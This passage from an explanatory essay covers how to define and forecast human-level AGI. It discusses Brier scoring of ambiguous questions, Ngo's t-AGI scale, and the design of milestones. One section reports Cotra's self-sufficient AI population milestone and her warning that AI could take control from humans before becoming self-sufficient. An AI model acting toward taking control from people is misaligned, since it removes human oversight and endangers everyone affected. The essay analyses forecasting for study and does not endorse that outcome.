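| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | An occupation does, a few tasks don't | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The more demanding definition may not account for the whole twenty-year difference, because the institute's experts aren't the people who forecast on Metaculus, and they answered months earlier. They might have given later dates for the Metaculus questions too. A commenter on Yitz's list suggested a good way to separate the effect of the definition from the effect of who answered and when, by asking the same forecasters a series of questions that differ only in their definitions. The forecasters would probably also notice and correct inconsistencies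 in their answers.

Forecasters also revise their own dates as AI develops. FutureSearch tracked a number of them and found that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Over a longer period the shift can be very large. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the median on Metaculus's harder question was once 50 years away. The looser exam rule is unlikely to explain much of the drop since then.

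### What an unclear question does to a forecaster's score

The Brier score is a common way to grade a probability forecast. It is the square of the difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

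The score rewards forecasters for stating what they really think. If someone believes that the probability is p but reports r, the score they should expect is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals p. Exaggerating or hedging therefore makes the expected score worse.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that a virtually human-level system will exist by the end of 2030, and a 30 per cent chance that a solidly human-level one will. At that date, only the virtually human-level system exists. If each had its own question, the forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on the first and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on the second, both good scores.

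Now suppose there was a single question about "AGI", and the forecaster took this to mean a virtually human-level system and answered 70 per cent. If the judge reads the word the same way, the question will resolve as yes, for a score of 0.09. If the judge thinks AGI can't have any gaps, it will resolve as no, for a score of (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The system and the forecaster's beliefs about AI are the same in both cases, but the second penalty is more than five times as large. It is also nearly twice the 0.25 the forecaster would have got by answering 50 per cent.

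A careful forecaster would allow for uncertainty about how the judge will read the question. If each reading is equally likely, the chance of a yes is the average of 70 and 30 per cent, or 50 per cent. That answer guarantees a score of 0.25, but the public learns very little from it. Someone who gave each of the two kinds of system a 50 per cent chance would make the same forecast, even though they expect a very different future.

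One bad score doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 30 per cent chance do happen. But ambiguous questions can distort even a long record. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance to each of a hundred AI milestones. By the forecaster's reading, 70 are reached, so the calibration is perfect and the average Brier score is 0.21. If strict judges reject 20 of those 70, only 50 count as reached. The forecaster now looks overconfident, and the average rises to 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50 per cent on every question.

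Forecasts need to be informative as well as calibrated. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated, but nobody learns when to bring an umbrella. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking Bots Are Closing the Gap* found that the best AI forecasting bot and the professional human forecasters in a real contest were both well calibrated, but the professionals were more accurate because they gave higher probabilities to events that happened and lower ones to events that didn't. A clear definition of human-level AGI won't give forecasters that skill, but it's hard to tell who has it without one.

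### Measuring AGI by the length of a task

Some researchers would replace the single threshold with a scale. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defines a t-AGI as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do each task. A 1-second AGI has to recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A 1-hour AGI can sit exams and give legal opinions, and a 1-day AGI can review scientific papers or negotiate business deals. A 1-month AGI can supervise a large project or found a startup.

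This scale describes the forgetful system better than a single yes or no does. The system could be a 1-day AGI but probably not a 1-month AGI, because most month-long tasks build on earlier work. The scale doesn't show other kinds of weakness, though. The tone-deaf system might be a 1-month AGI, since few tasks of any length involve music, but users couldn't tell from that label that it is tone-deaf.

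The definition also uses "most" twice. A 1-month AGI could lose to the experts on 49 per cent of month-long tasks and get the same label as a system that lost on only a few. Ngo doubts that the exact standard of expertise matters much, and expects that a system able to do a task at all will usually do it cheaply. He may be right if abilities improve together, but if they don't, two 1-month AGIs could be good at very different things.

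One commenter argued that tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. He expected that a model could soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which takes a person about a month. But he had also spent a month or two designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, and had built up a set of new concepts as he worked. He thought language models would never manage that without an algorithmic breakthrough. Ngo replied that an expert's summary after a month would also explore a rich set of connected ideas, so AI would take longer to match it than the commenter thought. He agreed that AI wouldn't become capable of all one-month tasks at once, but expected the gaps between them to be shorter than people would otherwise predict.

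The time limit also doesn't account for what the expert learned earlier. The same commenter pointed out that the physicist Ed Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second because he had thought about it for years. Ngo considered it unfair to choose questions from one person's private specialty. But employers care about this kind of knowledge, and a system that can't build it up has a bottleneck weakness that tests of one-second answers may miss.

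A scale lets people check a forecast before its final date. Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which would put multi-day work six or seven years away. Another commenter expected slow growth, then acceleration as AI systems began to speed up AI research. The two forecasts differ for the years in between. METR's measurements come closest to testing them, but its horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview meant success half the time on software tasks. It doesn't show that the model was a 16-hour AGI, which would have to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks of that length.

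Ngo also gave better than even odds that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human on any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. In early 2026, Benjamin Todd still thought that models often failed at simple web navigation. If Todd was right, the prediction failed on a strict reading of "any task", though someone who takes "any" to mean "nearly any" could still defend it.

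### Could AI carry on without people?

In late 2025 or early 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI takeover risk, disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She wrote that the model still couldn't do some useful cognitive work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She attributed its trouble with long, open-ended projects partly to weak learning on the job and inflexible long-term memory.

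That is a good answer if the definition requires virtually all cognitive tasks. It is weaker if we use OpenAI's definition, which requires only "most economically valuable work", because one unprofitable vending machine doesn't show that a system fails at most work. The weaknesses in learning and memory matter much more, since they affect so many jobs. Cotra didn't want a long argument about the word "AGI", which she tries to avoid and thinks is easy to water down.

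Her alternative is a completely self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would need robots to repair power stations and data centres. Once existing hardware could hold no more copies, they would also have to mine quartz, make chips and construct buildings. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

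This milestone doesn't require a list of domains. A weakness that stopped the systems from repairing their own chip factories would matter, however well they did in exams, but tone-deafness wouldn't, because maintaining a power grid doesn't require music. Since the milestone is about a population, one system could also make up for another's gaps. A million copies of the forgetful system might survive if other systems kept good enough records for them.

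The self-sufficiency milestone depends on both what AI can do and what people have let it do. If humans still look after the power stations, AI systems may be unable to take over that work in time, even though they could have learned it. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects companies to automate quickly once they can, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future. She chose the milestone because an AI population that killed everyone before it could sustain itself would also destroy itself. She adds that AI could take control from humans while still relying on them for some physical work, so it would be a mistake to wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

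A few weaknesses can make it unclear whether an AI system counts as human-level AGI. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research and many robots are at work, but people still do odd jobs throughout the system and nobody knows whether they are replaceable. Suppose only 40 technicians worldwide can fix a certain lens in chipmaking machines. If they vanished, the AI systems might learn to do it in a month, or they might run out of chips. A test could remove the technicians from one factory for a year, but no acceptable test could remove everyone. Her milestone is therefore much better for exposing disagreements than for producing forecasts that someone can score.

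### A scheme that people can use

Second Thoughts' older post *Toward Better AI Milestones* explains why it helps to define a test in advance. When a program passes a test and people can see how it did so, they tend to decide that the test never required intelligence, and somebody proposes a new one. If the definition was written beforehand, they at least have to admit that they have changed it. But the definition also has to exclude easy successes. In 1984 a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page book by a program called Racter, in which a jackal skips "happily and sloppily" and watches a crow. That book would have met a milestone defined only as the first book by an AI.

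The standard set by a fixed test can also shift if the work it measures changes. Second Thoughts considers scoring AI by the share of open requests on public software projects that it can handle. As AI improves, it will complete the requests it can handle and leave the rest, so the score may stay close to zero forever. Job descriptions may change in the same way, as people move to the parts of their work that AI does badly. The Forecasting Research Institute partly avoids this problem by comparing AI with professionals' performance in 2025.

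A scheme should also state how it classifies a system with a few weaknesses. If it uses separate labels for "virtually" and "solidly" human-level systems, and names the domain in which a system falls short, forecasters can give each label its own probability. They don't have to guess whether a future judge will overlook poor memory, and readers can see how much of the forecast depends on memory.

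What to measure depends on how someone will use the answer. Suppose a hospital wants to know when an AI system could manage its pharmacy's stock for a month. A useful question is whether, by the end of 2029, a system relying only on its own notes will make no more serious errors over a month than the median of 50 newly trained technicians. The hospital would have to define a serious error and decide whether a single dangerous one means failure regardless of the total. The tone-deaf system could pass, but the forgetful one could pass only if its notes were good enough, which the hospital would learn before putting it in charge.
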